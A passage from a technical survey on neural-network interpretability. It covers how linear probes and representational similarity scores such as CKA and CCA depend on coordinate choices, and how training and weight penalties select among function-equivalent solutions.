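Logistic probes can have the same problem with fewer coordinates. If a flat boundary separates the two training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. Gradient descent then gradually approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and the width of a gap depends on the coordinates.

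### Standardising and whitening

Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes any rescaling of individual neurons, so it suits a ReLU layer. In the two-neuron example, it would restore perfect accuracy.

But standardising each coordinate makes a ridge probe sensitive to rotations. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1. Standardising gives both variance 1. If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has variance 50.5, so standardising divides both by the same number, and the underlying directions still have variances in the ratio 100 to 1. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, where rotations preserve the network's function, standardising therefore makes the probe depend on the choice of coordinates, which it otherwise wouldn't.

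Whitening makes a ridge probe invariant to every map in GL(d), because the whitened versions of X and XA differ only by a rotation, which the penalty ignores. This holds as long as no coordinate is a weighted sum of the others on the training data. The drawback is again that weak directions count as much as strong ones. In the digit network of *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, the variances of the main directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening enlarged the weakest direction about 49 times relative to the strongest. If that direction contains mostly noise, the penalty no longer suppresses it.

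### Probes based on neighbours and averages

A nearest-neighbour probe gives an input the most common label among the training inputs closest to it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* also tested how stable those neighbours are in a small image classifier, by applying a function-preserving map that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another. The nearest neighbour by cosine similarity changed for about 37 percent of the images, while the network's predictions all stayed the same. The probe's accuracy would probably change less than that, since an image's new neighbour often has the same label as the old one.

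A difference-of-means probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as its weights. If this difference is the row vector δ, an input with activation x has the score xδᵀ. After the map A, the score becomes xAAᵀδᵀ, and AAᵀ doesn't cancel.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this. Its weights are w = S⁻¹δᵀ, where S is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The map A turns S into AᵀSA, so the new weights are

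(AᵀSA)⁻¹Aᵀδᵀ = A⁻¹S⁻¹δᵀ = A⁻¹w,

which is what an invariant probe requires.

For example, suppose the average activations of two equally common classes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. LDA and the difference-of-means probe both classify 92 percent of new inputs correctly. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, LDA stays at 92 percent, but the difference-of-means probe falls to 84 percent because the second coordinate now has almost no effect on its output.

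| Probe | Ignores rotations | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores stretches of single neurons | Ignores every invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, one best fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LDA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge, fixed λ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ridge, λ chosen for each network | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ridge on standardised activations | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ridge on whitened activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
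| Gradient descent, stopped early | Yes | No | No | No |
| Smallest weights that fit perfectly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Difference of means | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Language-model researchers often probe the residual stream. With RMSNorm, the changes of coordinates that always preserve the network's outputs are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. These don't affect a ridge probe's accuracy if λ is chosen separately for each network. The values in an attention head can undergo any invertible linear map without changing the outputs, so probing them requires LDA, whitening or an unpenalised probe.

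### Angles between probe directions

Researchers also compare the weights of different probes. The cosine between two probes' weights can depend on the coordinates even when both probes' accuracies don't, so a cosine near 0 isn't enough to conclude that the network represents the two concepts independently. Suppose two ideal probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Tripling the first neuron's activations changes the weights to (⅓, 1) and (⅓, −1), which have a cosine of −0.8.

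The cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector also depends on how the activations are scaled. Yao and colleagues point out that a difference of means is a displacement, so it changes in the same way as the activations, while probe weights change in the opposite way. If both start as (1, 1) and we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, the displacement becomes (10, 1) and the probe weights become (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. A displacement can therefore steer a network in any coordinates, but using it as a probe or using probe weights for steering requires a choice of geometry.

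*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a way to choose among equivalent solutions for the last layer of a language model. The dot product of the activation f(x) with the difference between two output vectors, g(queen) − g(king), is the log-odds of "queen" against "king" as the next word, so this difference acts as a probe. Park and colleagues show that, as with word2vec, training doesn't determine the angles between such differences.

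They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, since English and French each have a word for "king" and one for "queen". A *causal inner product* is a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that the word is French, for example, shouldn't help us guess its gender. They then use

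⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(g)⁻¹v,

where u and v are differences between output vectors and Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the output vectors. An invertible map of those vectors also changes Cov(g), and the two changes cancel. Multiplying a probe direction by Cov(g)⁻¹ turns it into a steering vector.

The assumption doesn't uniquely determine this formula. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and making d separable concepts perpendicular fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues set the remaining d by a convenient choice and say they have no principle for it. Their proof also requires d mutually separable concepts, which means 4,096 for the LLaMA-2 model they tested, but they examined 27.

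Most pairs of those 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but related concepts, such as those about verb forms, were not. Adding the steering vector for gender made "queen" more likely than "king" without making the capitalised "King" more likely than "king". The steering result is the better evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that even random, untrained output vectors show the same geometry after whitening. Some of the similarity between verb concepts may be equally uninformative. The differences between "walk" and "walked" and between "walk" and "walking" are both calculated by subtracting the vector for "walk", so their cosine would be about ½ even if all the word vectors were random.

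Acharya and colleagues tested whether this geometry helps transfer a concept's direction from one language to another. They aligned the two languages with a rotation, either directly or after whitening each with its own Cov(g). Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3 percent of the time. When they replaced the main directions of Cov(g) with random ones but kept its variances, the figure was 51.0 percent. The particular directions in Cov(g) therefore gave no measurable benefit. The steering result concerned a different use of the inner product, so this finding doesn't contradict it.

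The proposal also covers only the last layer, while researchers often probe earlier ones. In LLaMA-2, the RMSNorm before the output already rules out most uneven stretches. But its gains can count as part of either the activations or the output vectors, and that choice changes the angles.

### What a probe leaves out

The invariance of an ideal probe is a weakness if the next layer doesn't share it. In an earlier example, a ReLU made two different inputs identical unless their values were first rotated by a quarter turn. A linear probe on the values before the ReLU separates the two inputs equally well with or without the rotation, but the rest of the network can distinguish them only if the values were rotated.

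Stretching the residual stream by different amounts in different directions changes what RMSNorm passes to the next block, but it doesn't change the accuracy of an ideal linear probe. If two layers have equal probe accuracy, a concept is therefore equally available to a linear classifier in both, but the layers that follow may not be able to use it equally well.

### Information relative to a predictor

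*Usable information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes this dependence on the predictor explicit. Almudévar and Ortega use it to compare networks. We first choose a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors. H(Y | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any member of 𝒱 can reach when it predicts the label Y from the representation Z, and H(Y | ∅) is the lowest loss without Z. The usable information is the difference,

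I(Z → Y) = H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | Z).

𝒱-information equals mutual information when 𝒱 contains every function, and measures what an ideal linear probe can extract when 𝒱 contains only linear classifiers. For example, suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two neurons is active, and all four combinations are equally common. The neurons determine the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But no linear classifier has a lower log loss than a coin flip, so the linearly usable information is zero.

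The invariance proof also applies to these families. An invertible map A leaves usable information unchanged if applying A or its inverse before any predictor in 𝒱 gives another predictor in 𝒱. Linear classifiers meet this condition for every A in GL(d). If the sum of their squared weights is limited, they meet it only for rotations and reflections, so penalised probes depend on the coordinates.

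Almudévar and Ortega define similarity similarly, as the share of one representation's variance that an allowed map can predict from the other. They compute this share in both directions and take the lower value. Allowing more maps can never lower this similarity. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, it was always highest for unrestricted linear maps with a shift, lower for rotations with uniform scaling, and lowest for rotations alone. For networks without convolutions, CKA closely followed the similarity computed with rotations and uniform scaling (R² = 0.94), and SVCCA followed it less closely (R² = 0.65).

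Allowing more maps makes it harder to tell networks apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this effect with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments of which of three images is the odd one out. For each model, they learned a matrix W and predicted the judgments from the similarity table XWWᵀXᵀ, so the geometry depended on the fit. They then generated artificial judgments from one fitted model, refitted all 20 to those judgments, and checked whether the model that had generated them was the best predictor. It was less than 80 percent of the time, even with 4.2 million training judgments, and less than half the time with 100,000.

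Reducing every model to 500 dimensions didn't help, so the errors didn't come merely from some models having more weights to fit. Restricting W made the true model easier to identify but lowered the accuracy of the predictions. Shrinking W towards zero could make predictions worse than using the original activations, so Avitan and Golan shrank it towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead. This penalty favours each model's original geometry, including any arbitrary part of it. The 20 models compute different functions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of equivalent solutions, but it shows that a flexible linear fit can make different models hard to tell apart.

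### Similarity scores as agreement between probes

CKA and CCA don't involve any labels, but Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that both measure how well probes on two networks agree, averaged over many tasks. Let z be a list of target values, one for each of the n inputs, and let X have centered columns. Harvey and colleagues choose the probe weights that maximise

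(1/n)zᵀXw − ½wᵀGw,

where the matrix G sets the penalty. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. The best weights are w = (1/n)G⁻¹Xᵀz.
2. The probe's outputs are Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n)XG⁻¹Xᵀ.
3. The second network's probe has outputs K_Y z, and the dot product of the two sets of outputs is zᵀK_X K_Y z.
4. If the entries of z are random and uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries in K_X and K_Y.

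Dividing by the sizes of the two tables turns this into a cosine. If G is the identity matrix, K_X is proportional to XXᵀ and the cosine is linear CKA. Other penalties give other scores:

| What the penalty covers | G | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | I | Linear CKA |
| Variance of the probe's outputs | XᵀX/n | CCA, for layers of equal width |
| Both, as in ridge regression | XᵀX/n + κI | Canonical ridge |

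CKA therefore reacts to uneven stretches because, like a ridge probe, it penalises large weights. CCA ignores stretches because its penalty depends only on the probe's outputs, which can stay the same after an invertible map. In the earlier example of two layers with 10 strong shared directions and 90 weak unrelated ones, the CKA of 0.999 means that probes with a weight penalty agree almost perfectly, and the CCA of 0.10 means that probes without one mostly don't.

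The average is over random targets, few of which resemble a task anyone would care about. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA and still agree poorly on a particular concept. A researcher can calculate the agreement on that concept directly by putting its labels in place of z. Harvey and colleagues also give the best and worst agreement over all targets of a fixed size, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X).

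The same analysis shows that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably rescaled representations is small, the outputs of their probes must be close on average. The reverse holds only when K_X and K_Y differ in few directions. If they differ slightly in many directions, the probes can agree well while the Procrustes distance is large.

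## Can networks that compute the same function have unrelated representations?

Networks that compute the same function can have unrelated representations, unless something besides the function constrains the weights. Braun and colleagues proved this for linear networks with one hidden layer, where they could write down every optimal set of weights. Some of these solutions allow almost any pattern of similarities between the hidden representations of different inputs. In the solutions with the smallest weights or the smallest activations, the training data completely determine those similarities.

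### Four families of solutions

As in the earlier linear example, an input x gives the hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. The columns of X are the training inputs, and the columns of Y are the targets. The columns of H = W₁X are the hidden activations for those inputs, and HᵀH contains their pairwise dot products. H is transposed relative to the representation matrices in the CKA formulas.

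The training loss is the mean squared error, which depends on the weights only through the product T = W₂W₁. Its gradient with respect to T is zero when

TXXᵀ = YXᵀ,

and every pair W₁, W₂ that satisfies this equation is a global optimum. There are no worse local minima as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower.

Braun and colleagues divide these optima into four families. *General solutions* only have to satisfy the equation. *Least-squares solutions* also have the smallest possible ‖W₂W₁‖², so they output zero for any input direction that never occurs in the training data. *Minimum-representation-norm solutions* have the smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the total size of the hidden activations and the output weights. *Minimum-weight-norm solutions* have the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖².

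A network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output shows how the families differ. It computes c(ax₁ + bx₂). Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 0) with target 2. A perfect fit requires ac = 1, but b can be anything because the second input is zero.

| Family | Weights in the small network | What stays free in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| General | ac = 1, any b | Any invertible map of the hidden activations, and the weights on irrelevant inputs, on absent inputs and on unused hidden directions |
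| Least-squares | ac = 1, b = 0 | The same, as long as absent inputs have no effect on the output |
| Minimum representation norm | a = 0.71, c = 1.41, any b | Rotations and reflections of the hidden activations, and the weights on absent inputs |
| Minimum weight norm | a = 1, c = 1, b = 0 | Rotations and reflections of the hidden activations |

Flipping the signs of all the weights gives another solution in each row. Absent inputs are directions that never occur in the data, and irrelevant inputs vary in the data but don't affect the optimal output.

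All least-squares solutions of a task have the same T, so they give the same output for every input. Two general solutions may give different outputs for inputs unlike the training data.

### Why most solutions allow almost any similarities

Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom on a task with 16 items arranged in a binary tree. The input for each item is a random vector of 16 numbers, and the 31 outputs indicate which branches the item belongs to. For a pea, the outputs for "alive" and "plant" are 1, and the output for "animal" is 0. The hidden layer has 16 neurons.

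Here X is a 16 × 16 matrix, and since its entries are random, it is practically certain to be invertible. We can choose any invertible 16 × 16 matrix H and set

W₁ = HX⁻¹ and W₂ = YH⁻¹.

The hidden activations are then W₁X = H, and the outputs are W₂H = Y, so the network fits the data perfectly. The product W₂W₁ = YX⁻¹ doesn't contain H, so every choice of H gives the same function. Braun and colleagues chose hidden activations that form a picture of an elephant when drawn as a 16 × 16 image. The resulting similarities between items have a clear structure that is unrelated to the tree. The same construction can make HᵀH any table of dot products that 16 linearly independent vectors can have.

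When X isn't invertible, the hidden activations of general and least-squares solutions have the form

H = Q√S VᵀX + ΓPX.

The first term contains the part of the input that the task requires. S and V come from the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map, and Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. The second term contains the irrelevant inputs PX, multiplied by Γ, which can be any matrix that still lets the second layer cancel their effect.

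The two norm-minimising families allow only one table each. For the tree task, the minimum representation norm gives

HᵀH = (YᵀY)^(1/2),

which depends only on the targets. If the 31 outputs correspond to the 31 nodes of a full binary tree, an item's dot product with itself is 1.85. With its nearest neighbour in the tree it is 0.85, and with more and more distant items it falls to 0.49, 0.26 and 0.11. The activations themselves still look unstructured because a rotation remains free, so the tree becomes visible only in the table.

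Minimizing the weight norm gives HᵀH = Xᵀ(TᵀT)^(1/2)X, which also depends on the input vectors. Because the inputs are random, the tree shows up only weakly.

### How a weight penalty removes the stretches

A network that copies two numbers through two hidden neurons shows why keeping the weights small rules out stretching the representation. For any invertible matrix A, the weights W₁ = A and W₂ = A⁻¹ copy the input perfectly. With A = I, the squared weights add up to 4. If we triple the first neuron's activations and undo this in the second layer, the sum rises to 9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1 ≈ 11.1.

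By the singular value decomposition, A is a stretch of the two coordinates by positive factors s₁ and s₂ between two rotations or reflections. Only the stretch affects the sum of the squared weights, which is

s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂².

Since s² + 1/s² = (s − 1/s)² + 2, each pair of terms is at least 2 and equals 2 only when s = 1. The sum is therefore smallest only when A is a rotation or reflection. All these solutions have the same table, XᵀAᵀAX = XᵀX, so CKA between any two of them is 1, and so is RSA with ordinary distances. Without the penalty, tripling one neuron can lower CKA to 0.78, as in the earlier stretched-neuron example.

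For a general two-layer linear network, the argument has five steps:

1. Start from weights with the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², and replace them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, where Q = I + εB for a tiny number ε and any matrix B.
2. This changes ‖W₁‖² by about 2ε tr(BW₁W₁ᵀ) and ‖W₂‖² by about −2ε tr(BW₂ᵀW₂), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
3. At a minimum, the two changes must cancel for every B, so W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. We call this matrix G.
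4. If QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ are also a minimum for some larger change Q, they satisfy the same equation, which gives (QᵀQ)G(QᵀQ) = G.
5. If the network uses every hidden direction, G is invertible and the only solution is QᵀQ = I, so Q is a rotation or reflection.

The penalty reduces the invariance group from GL(d) to O(d), so scores that are invariant to O(d) no longer depend on an arbitrary choice. Mu and colleagues' penalty on word2vec had the same effect. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same reduction at each hidden layer of a linear network of any depth.

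To limit how the weights can be split between layers, the penalty has to apply to each matrix separately. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) compares penalties for networks that learn to reproduce their own input. The simplest such network has one weight per layer and minimises x²(1 − w₂w₁)² plus a penalty. With x² = 4 and a penalty strength of 1, penalising (w₂w₁)² gives w₂w₁ = 0.8 but leaves the split between the two weights free, as in Steck and colleagues' first objective. Penalising w₁² + w₂² instead makes the two weights equal, at about 0.87 or −0.87.

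In the second case the product is 0.75 instead of 1, so the penalty has also changed the function. At a strength of 4 or more, both weights would be zero. The norm-minimising solutions of Braun and colleagues avoid this because they have the smallest norm among the solutions that fit the data optimally. Networks trained with an ordinary weight penalty match these solutions only approximately.

### Random walks through the solutions

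Braun and colleagues then simulated what a researcher would measure on such networks. They used networks with six inputs, 16 hidden neurons and two outputs, on small random tasks with four training examples. Each simulation moved through one family in 100 small random steps while the network stayed at an optimum.

The first measurement was *linear predictivity*, which neuroscientists often use to compare a network with a brain. A ridge regression predicts one network's hidden activations from another's, and the score is R². Over ten random walks, pairs that computed the same function scored slightly higher on average than pairs that didn't, but the score depended more on which families the two solutions came from. For networks with different functions, R² was highest when predicting from a least-squares solution and lowest when predicting from a minimum-weight-norm solution. For networks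 with the same function, it was lowest when predicting a least-squares solution from a norm-minimising one.

This asymmetry arises because the networks keep different amounts of the input. A least-squares solution usually keeps the irrelevant inputs, so its activations for the four examples are linearly independent, and a linear map can turn them into any other network's activations. A norm-minimising solution keeps only the two directions that the outputs depend on, which isn't enough to predict the activations of a network that keeps four. More training examples wouldn't remove the asymmetry. Hidden activations in a linear network are a linear function of the input, so the activations of a network that keeps the whole input can always predict those of one that doesn't. R², whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks compute the same function.

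The second measurement was RSA, computed as the Pearson correlation between two tables of distances. If either network was a least-squares solution, the correlation drifted unpredictably during the walk, even when both networks computed the same function throughout. With four inputs, each table contains only six distances, which makes large swings likely. More inputs might have given smaller swings, but the formula for H doesn't guarantee this.

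If both networks minimised a norm, the correlation stayed constant. It was 1 when they computed the same function and minimised the same norm, but below 1 when they computed the same function and minimised different norms. The network that copies its input shows how much the choice of norm can matter. With the smallest weights, the variance of each hidden direction is proportional to the variance of the number it copies. With the smallest activations, it is proportional to the standard deviation. Suppose the network copies 100 uncorrelated numbers, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. CKA between the two solutions is then 0.75, although both copy the input perfectly. Minimising a norm can make the similarities unique, but they still depend on which norm is minimised.

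Braun and colleagues also trained a linear decoder on the hidden activations at the start of a walk and kept it fixed, and its error rose quickly. A rotation alone can cause this, so a fixed decoder can fail even when RSA detects no change. A decoder refitted at each step would have kept working, because the second layer still maps the activations to the right output. Neuroscientists have observed that brain responses to a familiar stimulus drift over weeks while behaviour stays stable, and the simulation shows that such drift can occur without any change in function.

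Networks that compute different functions can also have the same hidden activations, as when learning changes only W₂. A perfect similarity score for a hidden layer therefore doesn't show that two networks give the same outputs.

### Which kinds of robustness constrain the representation

If most solutions have arbitrary similarities, it is surprising that the similarities in separately trained networks often resemble each other. Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that would favour the norm-minimising families.

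Accuracy on new data doesn't determine a network's representation, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, and each product allows many different representations. Robustness to input noise doesn't determine it either. If each input number receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected loss rises by ½σ²‖W₂W₁‖², which also depends only on the product. The least-squares solutions have the smallest increase, and their representational similarities are almost arbitrary.

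Noise in the weights has a different effect. Take a network with one weight per layer and w₂w₁ = 1, and add independent noise of variance σ² to both weights. For an input of 1, the output becomes

(w₂ + e₂)(w₁ + e₁) = 1 + w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the noise, so the expected squared error is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. If σ is small, this is about 2σ² when both weights are 1 and about 100σ² when they are 10 and 0.1. Noise in the input would cause the same error in both networks.

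For the full network, with suitably scaled noise in each layer, Braun and colleagues prove that weight noise raises the expected loss by a constant plus

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²) / 2P,

where P is the number of training examples. The minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise exactly this quantity, so they are the most robust, and their similarities are fixed. With noise in both the inputs and the weights, the same solutions are best if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that case, the two norms also select the same similarities. For other inputs, the best solution depends on their statistics.

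The result depends on the noise being the same size for small and large weights. If the noise were proportional to each weight's size, the output in the small example would be w₂w₁(1 + e₂)(1 + e₁), and every split would be equally robust. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise may help explain why networks and brains develop similar representations, but caution that this is a bias towards certain solutions rather than a general principle.

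### ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits

Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained it from small initial weights, and the similarities between its hidden activations clearly showed the ten digit classes. They then changed the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit for every training image to stay the same.

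This result is weaker than the linear one because the output probabilities could change as long as the predicted digits didn't. A second experiment therefore used only changes that preserve the network's function exactly, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them and adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Even then, the class structure could disappear from the table of similarities.

For the noise tests, they trained networks from eight random starting points and altered each in four ways.

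| Change to the trained network | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Larger incoming weights, smaller outgoing weights | Same as before the change | More errors |
| Extra neurons with no outgoing weights | Same as before the change | More errors |
| Duplicated neurons with halved outgoing weights | Same as before the change | More errors, but fewer than with the other extra neurons |
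| Different weights on input directions absent from the training data | More errors | Same as before the change |

Without noise, none of these changes raised the test error. The pattern agrees with the linear theory. Duplication does less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

CKA would not detect two of the changes: rescaling every neuron by the same factor and duplicating every neuron once. Each multiplies the whole table of similarities between inputs by one number, and CKA ignores overall scale. Networks can therefore differ in how well they tolerate weight noise even when the CKA between them is 1.

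### How far the results extend

The complete description of the optima covers only linear networks with two layers of weights. Nobody has an equivalent description for general nonlinear networks, so the MNIST experiments show that unrelated representations are possible, but not how common they are.

A weight penalty also restricts how neurons in a ReLU network can be rescaled. Rescaling a neuron changes the lengths p and q of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors but not their product, so p² + q² is smallest when p = q. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions on the neurons, among networks related by the known function-preserving changes, those with the smallest total squared weights all have the same table of similarities. Neurons that contribute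 nothing to the output don't affect this table, and neither does making the network wider.

If the weights don't have to be as small as possible, the range of possible scores grows as the network gets wider. When there are few enough inputs that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), a wide enough network can compute any given one-hidden-layer ReLU function and still have a correlation close to 1 or −1 with any reference table. The proof requires P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the function needs, where P is the number of inputs. That is 44 extra neurons for 10 inputs but 4,949 for 100, so many networks compared in practice may be too narrow to reach the most extreme scores.

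All the linear results also assume an exact optimum, but real training usually stops before reaching one. Braun and colleagues constructed their unusual solutions deliberately, and their analysis holds however a network reached its weights, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such solutions. Training may well favour some solutions even without a penalty. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning the identity* for a linear network that learns to copy its input.

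## Does training pick among equivalent solutions at random?

Training doesn't pick among equivalent solutions at random. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with more similar representations than networks drawn arbitrarily from the solution set, just as GloVe's original vectors scored better than most random maps of those vectors. If every run ends in the same small part of the solution set, the size of the rest hardly matters. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a low similarity score may be an artefact. But even if training makes the same choice every time, that choice can have little to do with what the network computes.

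### Gradient descent respects rotations but not stretches

Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotations should not change a similarity score but stretches should, because the two affect gradient descent differently. This difference appears in a linear network with one hidden layer, whose loss depends only on the product W₂W₁. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, the gradient for W₁ is W₂ᵀG.

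Suppose a second network starts at QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, so it computes the same function as the first. Its first-layer gradient is Q⁻ᵀW₂ᵀG, but to stay equivalent to the first network through the same Q, it would need the gradient QW₂ᵀG. If Q is a rotation, Q⁻ᵀ equals Q and the two networks stay equivalent throughout training. If Q triples one neuron's activations, the gradient for that neuron's incoming weights becomes a third as large, but it would need to be three times as large, so after one step the two networks generally compute different functions.

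Random starting weights usually come from a distribution that rotation doesn't change. Gradient descent is therefore equally likely to reach any rotated version of a solution, but more likely to reach some stretched versions than others. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the relative scale of different directions carries information. They add that networks trained from different seeds have similar high-variance directions, and that distances between activations are useful in other tasks, such as transferring style between images.

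### How the starting weights and the noise select a stretch

In a linear network, we can work out which stretch training selects. With very small training steps, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant because both terms change at the same rate. Much of the theory of linear networks centres on this conserved difference, as Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*.

With one weight per layer, the constant is w₁² − w₂². Suppose the loss is lowest when w₂w₁ = 1. Starting from w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.01, training ends near 1.002 and 0.998. Starting from 3 and 0.1, it ends near 3.02 and 0.33, so the hidden activation is about three times as large as in the first case, although both networks compute the same function.

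Small starting weights make the conserved difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ nearly zero, so training ends with W₁W₁ᵀ ≈ W₂ᵀW₂, as in the solutions with the smallest weights. In both cases, the product W₂W₁ determines every dot product between hidden activations. Two runs that learn the same product from small weights therefore have a CKA close to 1, even without a penalty. With large starting weights, training can instead preserve an uneven stretch present at the start. Training also conserves a similar quantity for each ReLU neuron, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights.

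Noise in training also favours some equivalent solutions over others. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a few examples, which to a first approximation adds a penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. In the network with one weight per layer, an error r on an input x gives gradients proportional to rxw₂ and rxw₁. Their squares sum to r²x²(w₁² + w₂²), which, for a fixed product w₁w₂, is smallest when the two weights have equal size.

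Ziyin and Chuang (2025) extend this to linear networks of any depth in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. Almost all solutions with the lowest loss have layers that don't match across networks, but the lowest-loss solutions with the smallest gradients match at every pair of layers, up to a rotation and uniform scaling. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed inputs. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) shows the same alignment in two deep linear networks trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits.

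The proof requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input, which is unlikely when a model is too simple to fit its targets. It also applies to the loss with the added penalty, not to the training steps. Ziyin and Chuang point out that SGD noise balances the gradients of neighbouring layers while a weight penalty balances their weights, and that these effects often conflict. Two laboratories could therefore each get reproducible representations that differ from the other's only because they used different learning rates or penalties.

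### Matching layers across ten networks

To test how consistent real networks are, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. By a sensible score, this should be the layer in the same position.

| Score | Correct layer found |
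|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Regression R² | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11 percent of the time.

CKA's result would not have held if training had stretched neurons by large random factors. Suppose two identical layers each have 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 in the first layer, and a different neuron's by 10 in the second, lowers their CKA from 1 to 0.03. If training had stretched every layer of every network this way, CKA would have depended mainly on which neurons it happened to enlarge, and the corresponding layer would rarely have scored highest.

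The test doesn't rule out milder stretches. In Armenta's experiment, random factors between 0 and 2 left CKA at 0.90 or higher, so the correct layer might still have scored highest. The classifiers also used batch normalisation, which gives each neuron (or each channel of a convolutional layer) the same variance and then multiplies it by a learned gain. Since the gains normally all start at 1, the architecture had already removed much of the freedom to stretch neurons. However, Kornblith and colleagues found, using CKA, that networks with and without batch normalisation learn similar representations, with the largest difference in the last convolutional layer.

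CCA may have failed because it favoured wide layers, so its failure isn't clear evidence that a score needs scale information either. Its chance level rises with width, and the early layers of these classifiers produce thousands of activations per image.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, where this problem does not arise. All twelve sublayers of the encoder had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. The table gives the percentage of sublayers matched correctly at four points in each sublayer. Guessing would match about 8 percent.

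| Score | After normalisation | After the learned gains | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Regression R² | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

All the scores did much better than chance. In the residual stream, CCA beat linear CKA by more than 20 points, even though CCA is unaffected by any stretching of the representations.

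The next weight matrix could absorb the learned gains without changing any output, so the network's function doesn't require them. But applying them raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6 to 95.6 percent, which means training must set them in a similar way on every run.

### Consistent choices that the function doesn't require

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied such choices in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks answered both perfectly on new lists.

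The last hidden layer must let a linear output layer read off the answers to both questions. But in *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent. Larger output weights on the hard feature make up for its smaller variance, so the network could also answer correctly with different shares.

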